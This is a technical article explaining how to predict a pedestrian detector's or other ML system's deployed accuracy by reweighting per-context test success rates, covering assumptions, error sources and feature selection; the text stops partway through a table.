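# Predicting deployed accuracy by reweighting test results across operating contexts

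## The reweighting formula and what it assumes

Reweighting predicts how often a system will succeed in a setting that differs from the one in which its developers tested it. A test score is an average over the situations in the test set. In deployment, the same situations may occur in different proportions, which will change the average success rate even though the system is the same. Anyone who knows the success rate in each kind of situation, and how often each kind will occur in the new setting, can calculate the new average. The calculation doesn't require examples from the new setting labelled with the right answer.

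Reweighting is useful because labelled data are expensive, while facts about a place are often free. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car's vision system that developers train and test in Palo Alto but intend for Seattle. They can learn how often it rains in each city from weather records, without filming and labelling Seattle's streets.

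A *context* is a type of situation in which the system operates, such as night with rain. *Context features* are the variables that define contexts. For example, time of day and weather, with two values each, give four contexts. The *test domain* is the mix of contexts in the test set, and the *operating domain* is the mix that the system will meet in use. The probability of context c is p_T(c) in the test domain and p_O(c) in the operating domain. The *success rate* g(c) is the share of cases in context c that the system handles correctly.

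### The formula applied to a pedestrian detector

To predict accuracy in the operating domain, multiply each context's success rate by the probability of that context in operation, and add up the products:

predicted accuracy = Σ p_O(c) · g(c), summed over all contexts c

For example, developers might test a vehicle's camera-based pedestrian detector on 1,000 pedestrians in photographs, most of them taken in clear daylight. Accuracy here means the share of pedestrians the detector finds, so false alarms do not affect it. The customer's vehicles, however, will operate in a rainier place and often after dark.

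| Context | Tests | Successes | Success rate g(c) | Test domain p_T(c) | Operating domain p_O(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 600 | 570 | 95% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Day, rain | 200 | 180 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Night, clear | 150 | 120 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Night, rain | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test score is 90%. The reweighted prediction for the customer is

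0.30 × 95% + 0.20 × 90% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.20 × 60% = 82.5%.

The score falls by 7.5 points because clear daylight drops from 60% of cases to 30%. Half of the lost share goes to clear nights, where the detector scores 15 points lower than in clear daylight, and half goes to rainy nights, where it scores 35 points lower, so the total drop is 0.15 × 15 + 0.15 × 35 = 7.5 points. Daytime rain keeps its share, so it doesn't affect the change. The score changes only when frequencies shift between contexts with different success rates. A detector that found 90% of pedestrians in every context would score 90% under any mix of them.

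The same number results from leaving the test cases ungrouped and counting some of them more heavily than others. Let s_i be 1 if the detector succeeded on test case i and 0 if it failed, and give each case the *importance weight* of its context, p_O(c) / p_T(c). The weighted average over all N cases is

(1/N) Σ [p_O(c_i) / p_T(c_i)] · s_i, summed over all test cases i

where c_i is the context of case i. Context c holds N · p_T(c) of the cases, and the detector succeeded on a share g(c) of them, so the context supplies N · p_T(c) · g(c) successes. Multiplying by the weight cancels p_T(c), and dividing by N leaves p_O(c) · g(c), which is the context's term in the original sum.

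The detector's weights are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The 570 successes in clear daylight count as 285, the 180 in daytime rain as 180, the 120 on clear nights as 240 and the 30 on rainy nights as 120. The weighted total is 825 out of 1,000.

The cancellation is exact only if p_T(c) is the share of cases that actually fell in context c. If the developers planned for 50 rainy-night cases, got 40 by chance, and still used the planned share of 0.05 in the weights, the contribution of rainy nights would be a fifth too low. Grouping by context avoids this mistake because each success rate is calculated from the actual number of cases.

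The weights also show how much the prediction depends on a few cases. One photograph of a rainy night counts eight times as much as one of a clear day, and the 50 rainy-night photographs carry a fifth of the total weight.

Reweighting can change which of two systems looks better. The developers of a second detector tested it on 2,000 pedestrians in the same proportions. It finds 90% of pedestrians on clear days and in daytime rain, 85% on clear nights and 80% on rainy nights. Its test score is 88.75%, which is 1.25 points below the first detector's. In the operating domain, however, it should reach 86.5%, four points more than the first. The first detector is better only in clear daylight, where it leads by five points, and that context's share falls by half. It trails by 20 points on rainy nights, whose share quadruples. A customer who compared only test scores would buy the first detector,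 which should miss 17.5% of pedestrians in the operating domain, compared with 13.5% for the second.

Such a reversal requires each detector to be more accurate than the other in at least one context. If one detector were at least as accurate as the other in every context, its overall accuracy would be at least as high whatever the context frequencies.

### Where the method comes from

Demographers have long made this calculation with age groups in place of contexts. Two Australian health surveys of 2004–05 show why. In every age group over 24, Indigenous Australians had higher rates of long-term circulatory disease than the general population. The rates were 12% against 4% at ages 35 to 44, and 42% against 33% from age 55. Yet the overall rate was 12% for Indigenous Australians and 18% for the whole population, because the Indigenous population was much younger. Age standardisation removes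 this distortion by applying each population's age-specific rates to one common set of age shares. A reweighted prediction likewise applies the accuracy in each context to the context shares of the operating domain.

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s. In *Measurement, Estimation, and Prediction of Software Reliability*, a report for NASA, Hecht (1977) distinguished three activities. Measurement means running a program to determine its reliability. Prediction means using the program's size and complexity to forecast its reliability before it exists. Estimation means taking measurements on an existing program and modifying them to represent a different operating environment. Reweighting is estimation in this sense, although later authors mostly call it prediction.

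Brown and Lipow had already proposed a formula for such an adjustment in 1975. Their starting point, as Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, recounts, was that testers often pick inputs that stress a program, so that the plain share of successful runs makes the program look worse than it will be in ordinary use. They divided the possible inputs into regions, each homogeneous in its tendency to produce failures, and weighted each region's failure rate by the probability that an operational input would come from it. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, writes the result as

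R = 1 − Σ (f_i / n_i) · P(E_i)

where R is the reliability and f_i is the number of failures in n_i runs from region E_i. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this is the reweighting formula expressed in failures. The first pedestrian detector fails at rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40%, the weighted sum of these is 17.5%, and R is again 82.5%. Farr had two objections: that it is impossible to determine which regions are homogeneous, and that subjective judgement about the probabilities introduces large errors. Both apply just as much to neural networks.

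Testers can avoid the weights by drawing their test inputs at random in operational proportions, as in a model that Tian attributes to Nelson. The estimate is then the plain success rate. However, testers must know the proportions before testing starts, and they need a new test for each new setting. Both this method and reweighting require finding out how people will use the system. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic procedure for this. An operational profile lists a system's operations and the probability of each. In an example from Musa (1999) about a telephone product, processing a fax call has probability 0.15.

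*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) uses a ratio similar to the importance weight. Bishop starts from a worst-case limit on a program's failure rate after a given amount of testing. To adapt the limit to a new profile, he multiplies each code segment's part of it by the ratio of the segment's execution rate in the new profile to its rate in testing. In his example, a program has two branches of equal length, and the tests take one of them only 1% of the time. If operation then divides evenly between the branches, the limit rises by a factor of about 17. Bishop concedes that the rule is open to challenge, because the inputs that reach a segment may change from harmless to failure-causing ones even if the segment runs as often as before.

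Statisticians use the ratio to correct for covariate shift, in which the inputs are distributed differently in use than in training but the relation between an input and its correct output stays the same. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed correcting for this shift when fitting a model by weighting each training example by the ratio of the two probability densities at that input. Later researchers used the same ratio in cross-validation to weight results on held-out examples. This is closer to the purpose here, which is to re-evaluate the system without changing it.

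The 2019 paper by O'Brien and colleagues applied the idea to trained neural networks and named the predicted quantity *ML Dependability*, defined as "the probability that a model will succeed when operated under specified conditions". They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had addressed how to evaluate a finished network under changed conditions. That may be right for neural networks, but the arithmetic was decades old, and they cited none of the earlier work on operational profiles or importance weighting.

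The paper's more distinctive contribution is to divide failures into task failures, which leave the task undone but harm nobody, and harmful failures, which cause harm whether or not the system completes the task. It calls their probabilities under the operating conditions Task Undependability and Harmful Undependability. The formula gives each one when the rate of that kind of failure in each context replaces the success rate. These two probabilities and the probability of success add up to 1. For a safety-critical system, the division matters more than the overall score, since a detector with fewer failures in total may still have more harmful ones.

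### Which assumptions the formula requires

In their 2019 derivation, O'Brien and colleagues consider a fixed, deterministic network and define a scenario as a set of values for variables that describe a situation. They assume that testing and operation share a domain of possible scenarios, and that the developers know how probable the scenarios are in each setting. The variables must be numerical, and the domain must be fully observed, meaning that the variables include everything in the environment and the system that affects the outcome. When there are too many scenarios to test one by one, they divide the domain into regions and require at least one test case in each.

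The formula doesn't require everything on this list. Numerical variables let the authors divide the domain into contiguous regions and find each region's probability by integrating a density over it. But the sum works with any contexts the cases can be sorted into, including categories such as "rain" as well as numerical ranges such as "between two and three inches per second".

In the paper, full observation guarantees that a given scenario always has the same outcome, so success in a scenario is either 0 or 1. An average over a context does not need this guarantee. If a detector finds 80 of every 100 pedestrians on clear nights, its success rate there is 80%, even if nobody can explain the 20 misses. The authors classify images and speech as partially observed, because countless different arrangements of pixels can all show a tree in the rain, and they left such domains for future work.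 The system does not need to be deterministic either, because if it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same input, g(c) averages over its attempts.

Of the two probability distributions, only the operating one is essential. The test probabilities appear only in the importance weights, where they can be calculated from counts of the test set.

Requiring a shared domain is also stricter than necessary. Every context that occurs in operation must have occurred in testing, a condition known as *coverage*, but the test set can include contexts that never occur in operation. If the test set contains snow and the customer operates in Singapore, the snow cases receive a weight of zero. One test per region is enough to compute the sum, but hardly enough to make it accurate, since a single case can only produce a success rate of 0% or 100%.

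The formula also requires an assumption that the 2019 list leaves out. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues, 2021) replaces scenarios with contexts. The features of a context may be categories, many different images may share one context, and success may vary from image to image within it. The paper instead assumes *stability within contexts*, which means that the expected performance in each context is the same in testing and in operation, while the frequencies of the contexts differ. (Its g(c) is an expected loss, with 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one, so the success rate is 1 − g(c).) It also relaxes the rule of one test per region by assuming the worst possible result in any context without tests.

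Stability within contexts is a demanding assumption because it covers everything the context features leave out. For example, the test set's clear nights may have been recorded on well-lit avenues, while the deployed system encounters clear nights on country roads. The formula treats them as interchangeable because both count as "night, clear". The assumption also requires the customer to run the version of the system that the developers tested, with a comparable camera in a comparable position.

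Full observation makes stability unnecessary for exact scenarios, since the outcome of each is then fixed. Stability is still needed once scenarios are grouped into regions, because a region's success rate depends on which of its scenarios occur most. In the simulated robot task of the 2019 paper, for instance, one kind of failure appeared only when an obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or slower, while the slowest region covered speeds from 0 to 1. If speeds near zero are more common in operation than in testing, the success rate in that region changes even though the variables describe every scenario completely. Finer partitions should therefore improve the predictions, as the paper states.

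### How the prediction can go wrong

When an assumption fails, we can write the resulting error exactly if we use separate symbols for quantities that the formula has so far treated as one. Let g_O(c) be the true success rate in context c in operation. Let g_T(c) be the rate the developers would find if they had unlimited test cases from the same source as their test set. Let m(c) be the rate they enter into the formula, which is the measured rate where they have test cases and an assumed value, such as zero, where they have none. Let q(c) be the context probability they enter, which is their estimate of the true p_O(c).

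The prediction is the sum of q(c) · m(c), and the true accuracy is the sum of p_O(c) · g_O(c). In any one context, adding and subtracting p_O(c) · m(c) splits the difference into two parts:

q(c) · m(c) − p_O(c) · g_O(c) = [q(c) − p_O(c)] · m(c) + p_O(c) · [m(c) − g_O(c)]

Where the context has test cases, adding and subtracting g_T(c) inside the last bracket splits that part again, into m(c) − g_T(c) and g_T(c) − g_O(c). Summing over all contexts gives four terms:

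prediction − true accuracy =

- Σ p_O(c) · [g_T(c) − g_O(c)] over tested contexts (success rates that differ within contexts)
- plus Σ [q(c) − p_O(c)] · m(c) over all contexts (wrong context probabilities)
- plus Σ p_O(c) · [m(c) − g_T(c)] over tested contexts (sampling error in the measured rates)
- plus Σ p_O(c) · [m(c) − g_O(c)] over untested contexts (untested contexts)

This identity holds for any values. A positive total means the prediction was too optimistic. To illustrate the terms, suppose the customer of the first pedestrian detector later learns the true values, which differ in three places from what the developers entered.

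| Context | Probability entered q(c) | True probability p_O(c) | Rate entered m(c) | True rate, test conditions g_T(c) | True rate, operation g_O(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 0.30 | 0.30 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Day, rain | 0.20 | 0.20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Night, clear | 0.30 | 0.25 | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Night, rain | 0.20 | 0.20 | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Snow | 0 | 0.05 | 0% (assumed) | none | 50% |

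The true accuracy is 81.0%, so the prediction of 82.5% was 1.5 points too high.

Success rates that differ within contexts account for +1.0 point. On clear nights, which make up a quarter of all cases, the detector finds 76% of pedestrians in operation but would find 80% under test conditions, which contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 point. The stability assumption fails here, usually because a hidden variable, such as street lighting, affects success and differs in frequency between testing and operation.

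Wrong context probabilities add 4.0 points to the predicted accuracy. The developers set the probability of clear nights 0.05 too high and the probability of snow 0.05 too low. The success rate is 80% on clear nights and is assumed to be zero in snow. These errors matter only to the extent that the success rates differ, because with equal rates they would cancel out.

The detector's long-run detection rate on rainy nights is 65%, but in the test it found only 30 of 50 pedestrians, or 60%. Rainy nights are a fifth of all cases, so this sampling error lowers the overall prediction by 1.0 point. If the test cases in each context are drawn at random, such errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the test, and they shrink as the number of cases grows.

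The untested context takes off another 2.5 points, because the developers' rule assigns zero success to snow, where the detector finds half of the pedestrians (0.05 × (0 − 50) = −2.5). An assumed rate above 50% would have made this term positive. The term should be considered together with the error in the context probabilities, since the developers had left snow off their list. In effect, they counted the one pedestrian in twenty who stood in snow as standing in a clear night, and so assumed an 80% chance of detection instead of 50%. This raises the predicted accuracy by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, which happens to equal the whole error.

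This term equals the whole error only because the other two cancel. The predicted accuracy of 82.5% and the observed 81.0% don't reveal that the detector had become worse on clear nights, or that bad luck in the test had hidden the change. A single close match between predicted and observed accuracy is therefore weak evidence that accuracy within each context has stayed the same. Comparing the rates context by context is a stronger check, but it requires labelled cases from the operating domain, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

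Running more tests in the same contexts reduces only the sampling error. Better statistics about the operating domain correct the context probabilities. Dividing the contexts more finely, for example by street lighting as well as by weather, can bring each context's success rate in testing closer to its rate in operation. But it also spreads the same 1,000 test cases over more contexts, so each measured rate is based on fewer cases, and some contexts may have none.

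## Choosing the contexts

The developers of the pedestrian detector sorted their photographs by time of day and weather. They could also have used street lighting, the pedestrian's distance from the camera, or the colour of the vehicle that carried the camera. The prediction can correct only for changes in the features they choose. A useful context feature affects success, has values that differ in frequency between the test domain and the operating domain, and can be measured in both.

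### Which features matter

Suppose the developers split each context c further by a feature v. The predicted accuracy becomes

Σ p_O(c) · [Σ p_O(v | c) · g(c, v)]

with the outer sum over contexts and the inner sum over the values of v. Here p_O(v | c) is the share of cases in context c that have the value v in operation, and g(c, v) is the success rate among such cases.

If v doesn't affect success, g(c, v) equals g(c) for every value of v. The shares add up to 1, so the bracket also equals g(c). If v affects success but its values have the same shares within each context in both domains, the bracket is the average the test already measured, which is again g(c). In either case, the developers can drop the feature without biasing the prediction.

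The feature's share within each context matters, not its share overall. For example, 30% of pedestrians might be far from the camera both in the test and in operation, but these distant pedestrians might appear equally often by day and by night in the test and mostly at night in operation. Dropping distance from the contexts would then make the predicted accuracy at night too high.

Street lighting on clear nights meets both conditions. Suppose 120 of the 150 clear-night photographs show lit streets and 30 show unlit roads. The detector found 102 pedestrians (85%) on the lit streets and 18 (60%) on the unlit roads. If 36% of the customer's clear-night pedestrians are on unlit roads, the customer's clear-night success rate is 0.64 × 85% + 0.36 × 60% = 76%. The developers did not split by lighting, so they entered 80%, the rate across all 150 photographs.

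A feature must also be measurable, meaning developers know its value for every test case and how often each value occurs in operation. Clothing colour probably affects pedestrian detection, but cities don't publish statistics on what people wear. Somebody would have to film the streets and find the pedestrians in the footage, which is most of the labelling work that reweighting is supposed to avoid.

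### What an unnecessary feature costs

Keeping a feature that shifts but has no effect on success makes the prediction less precise. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022), in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, derived the size of this loss for randomised medical trials, where researchers reweight the patients in a trial to match the patients whom doctors will treat. If the extra feature is independent of the others, the variance of the estimate in large samples grows by the factor

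Σ p_O(v)² / p_T(v), summed over the values of v.

The same factor applies to a reweighted success rate. Say white vehicles took 900 of the 1,000 test photographs and red ones took 100, while the customer's fleet is half white and half red. Splitting by vehicle colour multiplies the variance by 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 ≈ 2.8, because the 100 photographs from red vehicles now count for half of the prediction. The developers would need about 2,800 photographs to regain the precision that 1,000 gave them without the split.

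If the customer's fleet is all red and the test vehicles were all white, no context that occurs in operation has any test cases. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *MANDOLINE*, in which an irrelevant feature is always positive in testing and always negative in operation. Every test case receives a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero however good the system is. Ignoring the feature solves the problem.

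Keeping a feature that affects success but doesn't shift can improve precision. Suppose two thirds of clear-night pedestrians are near the camera in both domains, and the detector finds 90% of those and 60% of the distant ones. The test set may contain too many near pedestrians by chance. Splitting by distance and using the known shares corrects for this, and lowers the variance of the estimated clear-night detection rate by about an eighth. Colnet and colleagues proved that such features reduce variance in large samples, and Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, had reached the same conclusion for surveys in which some people don't respond.

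| | Same frequency in both domains | Frequency changes |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on success | No bias to correct, little effect on precision | No bias to correct, lower precision |
| Affects success | No bias to correct, higher precision | Corrects bias |

For the bottom right cell, Little and Vartivarian found that weighting also tends to improve precision, as long as the weights stay moderate.

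One recommendation for survey statisticians is to look first for variables that predict the outcome, and only then for variables that predict who responds. Colnet and colleagues note that some practical guides recommend including as many variables as possible. This advice makes sense because running more tests can make up for poor precision but not for a missing variable. However, it assumes that the test set is large enough to cover all the contexts.

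### How fine the contexts should be

Every added feature multiplies the number of contexts. Three features with ten bins each give 1,000 contexts, and six give a million. If the developers' 1,000 photographs fell at random into 1,000 equally likely contexts, about 370 contexts would be empty. With a million contexts, at least 99.9% would be empty.

Real contexts are not equally likely, so gaps appear much earlier. Little and Vartivarian simulated surveys with only ten cells. When response rates varied strongly between cells, respondents from the scarcest cell made up about 0.55% of the people sampled. For each of these settings, they simulated 1,000 samples of each size and had to discard between 104 and 134 samples because a cell had no respondents.

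Coarse contexts can hide differences in accuracy, while fine ones can contain too few photographs to measure it reliably. The single context "night, clear" combined lit streets and unlit roads, where detection rates differed by 25 points. Splitting rainy nights by lighting as well would leave perhaps 40 photographs of lit streets, with the pedestrian found in 26, and 10 of unlit roads, with the pedestrian found in 4. One more success among those 10 would raise the measured rate from 40% to 50%.

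The best compromise therefore depends on the size of the test set and where the boundaries are. Merging two contexts with equal success rates does no harm, so ten brightness bins may be more than necessary if accuracy is constant across the brightest six. Bins of equal width tend to leave the extremes almost empty, while bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this but may combine dusk with full darkness.

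### Selecting features from the test results

In their 2021 paper, O'Brien and colleagues automate the choice. Their method ranks the candidate features by how much they reveal about the system's failures, then decides how many to keep. The ranking uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the loss L (1 for a missed pedestrian, 0 for a detected one) and a feature C, it is

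I(L; C) = Σ p(l, c) · log [p(l, c) / (p(l) · p(c))], summed over all values l of L and c of C.

Mutual information is zero when the feature and the loss are independent, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The detector misses 6.25% of pedestrians by day and 25% at night, so time of day has 0.037 bits of mutual information with the loss. It misses 8% in clear weather and 16% in rain, so weather has 0.009 bits.

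Two features may carry the same information, so the method subtracts the overlap. The score of a candidate C is

I(L; C) − Σ I(C′; C), summed over the features C′ already chosen.

In the detector's test set, rain is equally common by day and by night, so the overlap between weather and time of day is zero and weather keeps its full score.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the feature with the highest mutual information with the loss.
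2. Recalculate the scores of the remaining features, choose the highest, and repeat until the features are in order.
3. Starting with the top feature alone, divide the test set at random into two halves. Measure the success rate in each context on one half, and use these rates to predict the accuracy on the other half from its context frequencies.
4. Record the absolute difference between predicted and observed accuracy. Repeat with new random halves and average the differences.
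5. Do the same with the top two features, the top three and so on, and keep the number that gives the smallest average difference.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the error to fall as they add useful features, then to rise as more contexts have no cases in the half of the data used to calculate the success rates.

They applied the procedure to Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, with 10,000 images from Berkeley Deep Drive, a dataset of driving scenes from across the United States. Each pedestrian counted as a separate case. The nine candidate features were time of day, weather, scene type, the brightness of the image, the brightness of the box around the pedestrian, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and three counts of the pedestrians in the image.

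Image brightness ranked first, followed by the road flag and scene type (highway, residential or city street). The number of pedestrians in the road, time of day and box brightness came next. Three features gave the smallest average error, 0.63 percentage points, in a test of one to six features with 50 random splits for each number. Ten brightness bins, two values of the flag and three scene types make 60 contexts.

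The selected features suit a safety analysis, since missing a pedestrian in the road is more dangerous than missing one on the pavement. However, only 484 of the 11,653 pedestrians were in the road, and these were divided among 30 of the 60 contexts, an average of 16 each. The share of pedestrians in the road is also hard to measure in a new city, because somebody has to locate the pedestrians first.

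### What the selection procedure can miss

The error of 0.63 points is weaker evidence for the three features than it seems, because a prediction without any features would do almost as well. That prediction would use the detection rate in one half of the test set as the forecast for the other half. If the split assigns 11,653 pedestrians individually, and the detector finds between 50% and 70% of them, the rates in two random halves differ by about 0.7 points on average.

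They could hardly do better, because both halves come from the test domain and have nearly the same mix of contexts. The running example shows how little can be learned from such a split. With 1,000 photographs and no features, the average error between halves would be about 1.51 points. Using time of day and weather as features reduces it to about 1.45, a difference smaller than the random variation in an average of 50 splits. For the customer, the same two features account for a change of 7.5 points.

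This check misses any feature that matters only after the shift. If all the test streets were lit, lighting would carry no information about failures and would rank last, even if half the customer's streets were dark. Developers can make the check harder by putting different cities or months in the two halves, so that the mix of contexts differs between them. Even then, the check reveals only the kinds of shift that occur somewhere in the test data.

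One problem with the score is that it compares quantities of very different size. Failures are rare, so in the running example no feature can carry more than 0.469 bits about them, while two features can easily share more than that with each other. For example, lit street lamps appear in 160 of the 200 night photographs and none of the day ones. Whether a photograph shows them carries 0.013 bits about the loss but shares 0.490 bits with time of day, so this feature scores −0.477 once time of day is in the list. A coin toss recorded with each photograph would rank higher, with a score of about zero.

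Yet the lamps are useful, since at night the detector finds 80% of pedestrians when lamps are in view and 55% when they are not. A better measure is *conditional mutual information*, the information a feature adds about the loss once the chosen features are known. Given time of day, the lamps add 0.007 bits and weather adds 0.010. In O'Brien and colleagues' ranking, time of day came fifth and weather was not in the top six. Both are related to image brightness, but we can't tell from the ranking alone whether they placed low because they were redundant or because the penalty was too large.

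Another problem is that two features may matter only in combination. A different detector might find 95% of pedestrians whose clothes contrast with the background, but only 60% of those whose clothes match it. If the four combinations of dark or light clothes and dark or light backgrounds are equally common in testing, the detection rate is 77.5% for each type of clothing and each type of background, so clothing and background each have zero mutual information with the loss. In operation, 80% of pedestrians might wear clothes that match the background. The detection rate would then fall to 67%, even if dark clothes and dark backgrounds were each as common overall as in testing.

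Scores of this form are much older than the 2021 paper. *Feature Selection* (2016) describes one called MIFS, which also subtracts a penalty for a feature's overlap with those already chosen, and a variant that divides this penalty by the number of chosen features. Dividing limits the penalty but doesn't account for what a feature adds in combination with others. Ignoring this can lead to gross errors, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Forward Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (2017). Vergara and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information*, also concluded that modern methods must account for these joint effects. O'Brien and colleagues cite this review, but their justification of the score assumes that each feature is related to the loss separately, which excludes joint effects.

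They chose the simpler score because the full calculation becomes intractable as the number of features grows. But nine candidate features form only 36 pairs, so developers can calculate the mutual information between the loss and each pair directly. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) describes a search for informative pairs that limits computation.

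### Expert lists, slicing functions and slice discovery

Experts can name features before any failure has occurred. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that human intuition and expert knowledge can identify features on which models systematically fail, with examples from deepfake detection and medical diagnosis. For automated driving, engineers already have a standard list in ISO 34503 (ISO, *Road Vehicles*, 2023). This is the current international standard for describing a driving system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is designed to function.

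ISO's draft from the year before, *Road Vehicles* (2022), divides the conditions into scenery (such as road type, junctions and surfaces), environmental conditions (such as rain, snow and illumination) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). It requires an objective measurement for every attribute. For example, it defines light rain as less than 2.5 mm per hour. It calls the conditions a system may encounter in deployment the *target operational domain*, and states that no practical definition will cover all of them.

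Such a list would have alerted the developers to snow and street lighting even if their test set contained neither. But it treats all attributes as equally important, so it doesn't help reduce dozens of them to three or four. An operational design domain also sets the limits within which a system may drive, which may not be where its success rate changes. For example, the contrast between clothes and background affects detection but isn't an obvious limit on where to drive.

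Developers can also write their own features as short programs, called slicing functions. In the MANDOLINE framework of Chen and colleagues, each function returns yes or no for each example. In a test of software that classifies the sentiment of reviews, one function might check for the word "not" to detect negation. The features are easy to measure in the operating domain because the functions can run on unlabelled data. The functions' quality depends on the developer's knowledge of the likely shift, and Chen and colleagues use a separate statistical model to allow for noisy functions when estimating weights. In one difficult setting where the functions captured the shift incompletely, designing them better reduced the estimation error by a factor of 2.86. The number of contexts can also grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no functions can produce 1,024.

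Automatic slice discovery searches the test results for groups of similar cases on which a model often fails. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), older methods cluster failures by their position in a network's internal representation and often produce incoherent groups, while newer ones tag each case with attributes and then group cases by tag. Tags are more useful for reweighting because developers can count how often each one occurs in the operating domain. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, mentions a tool, SliceTeller, that searches for frequent patterns in a model's predictions and metadata. Such a search can find combinations of features that a one-at-a-time ranking would miss.

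*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups the errors of networks that first predict human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predict the label from those concepts. It identifies the concepts that most affect the network's predictions for the misclassified cases, clusters the cases by these concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine membership. The method requires this type of network, and training one requires concept labels. The researchers acknowledge that some clusters reflect noise, and they rank the clusters so that developers examine the most coherent ones first.

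For object detectors like the one in the running example, *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes hypotheses about where the detector fails and then tests them statistically. It also introduces a benchmark of real detector failures annotated by experts.

To use a discovered slice as a context, developers need a rule that assigns successful cases to it as well as failures, because a cluster made only of failures has a success rate of zero by construction. Searching many groups also makes the worst ones look worse than they are. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of cases everywhere, and a search examines 100 groups of 20 cases each. In about two out of three such searches, the worst group will show a success rate of 70% or less by chance. The success rates in the formula should therefore come from test cases that weren't used to find the slices.

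Slice discovery is best used to add candidates to an expert list. It can suggest features that nobody thought of, but only where the test set already contains failures. Mutual information can then help rank the candidates, but developers should not drop a feature that experts expect to matter just because it barely varies in the test data.

### Signs of a bad choice

Nearly equal success rates in every context may mean that the system is robust, or that the features miss what makes it fail. Developers should compare the differences between contexts with their sampling error, which is about four points for a 90% success rate measured on 50 cases. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the features may also be inadequate if the within-test error stays flat or rises as features are added. But even the useful features in the running example lower that error by only 0.06 points, so a flat curve is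 weak evidence that the features are inadequate.

When contexts are too fine, much of the operating probability falls in contexts with few or no test cases. The prediction then depends on a few test results or on assumed success rates. Merging neighbouring bins, or removing a feature that has no plausible effect on success, is usually better than keeping more contexts than the test set can cover.

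Developers can also check their choice of contexts by adding a plausible feature and seeing whether the prediction changes. For example, splitting clear nights by street lighting lowers their expected rate from 80% to 76% and the customer's prediction from 82.5% to 81.3%. If such a change is larger than the extra sampling error from the split, the original contexts combined cases that should have been separate. The new feature helps only if its frequency in operation comes from data. If the developers had guessed that 10% of the customer's clear-night pedestrians were on unlit roads, instead of 36%, they would have predicted 82.5% for clear nights, which is further from the truth than the original 80%.

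## Estimating how often each context occurs in operation

The developers of the pedestrian detector need the probability of each context in the customer's operating domain. They can take it from public statistics or usage logs, or estimate it by having people or software label the context of each case in a sample of footage.

### Sources of context probabilities

Weather records, daylight tables and traffic counts are available before the customer's vehicles start operating, but they describe conditions in the area, which may differ from the conditions the vehicles operate in. An airport weather station, for example, counts every hour of rain, including hours when the vehicles are parked. Public statistics also have gaps. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers but could not match the two by time of day, because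 the official figures don't break down human mileage that way.

Filling such a gap with an estimate can change the result considerably. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) interpolates between the mileage milestones of Waymo, a driverless taxi company, to estimate a total of about 116 million miles in four cities. The crash rate would be 6.3 per million miles if the total were 100 million miles, and 4.8 if it were 130 million.

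Logs of use record where and when vehicles drove, but they exist only where the vehicles already operate. They can also inherit the errors of the system under evaluation. If the vehicles use the detector being evaluated to count pedestrians, the log omits everyone the detector missed. Of every 100 pedestrians in the customer's domain, the log would include 28.5 on clear days, 18 in daytime rain, 24 on clear nights and 12 on rainy nights. Rainy nights would make up 14.5% of the log instead of 20%, and the predicted accuracy would be 84.5% instead of 82.5%. Dividing each count by the detector's success rate in that context removes this bias, as long as the detector raises no false alarms and its success rates in operation match those measured in testing.

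People can label a random sample of footage instead. If they find 200 pedestrians and note the time of day and weather for each, the estimated share seen on rainy nights has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Together, the errors in all four shares give the predicted accuracy a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, before counting the sampling error in the test results.

The labellers could also check how many of the 200 pedestrians the detector found. That would measure accuracy directly, but with a standard error of 2.7 points. Using the sample only to estimate context shares gives a more precise result, even after allowing for error in the test results, because the success rates come from the 1,000 test photographs. However, this method requires stability within contexts, which the direct check does not. Both methods need a sample that represents the whole period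 of use. For example, footage from one wet week in November would overstate the share of rain, even if people labelled it carefully.

Software can label far more footage than people can, which makes the sampling error negligible. But it mislabels some cases, and labeling more footage doesn't reduce the error this causes.

### The unit of exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity over which a rate is calculated, such as miles, hours, encounters or requests. The context probabilities must use the same unit of exposure as the success rate. The detector's success rate is per pedestrian, so p_O(c) must be the share of pedestrians in context c, not the share of hours or miles.

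If the customer's figures of 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20 had been shares of driving hours, the shares of pedestrians would be different, because fewer people walk at night and in the rain.

| Context | Share of driving hours | Pedestrians per hour | Share of pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 0.30 | 50 | 0.50 |
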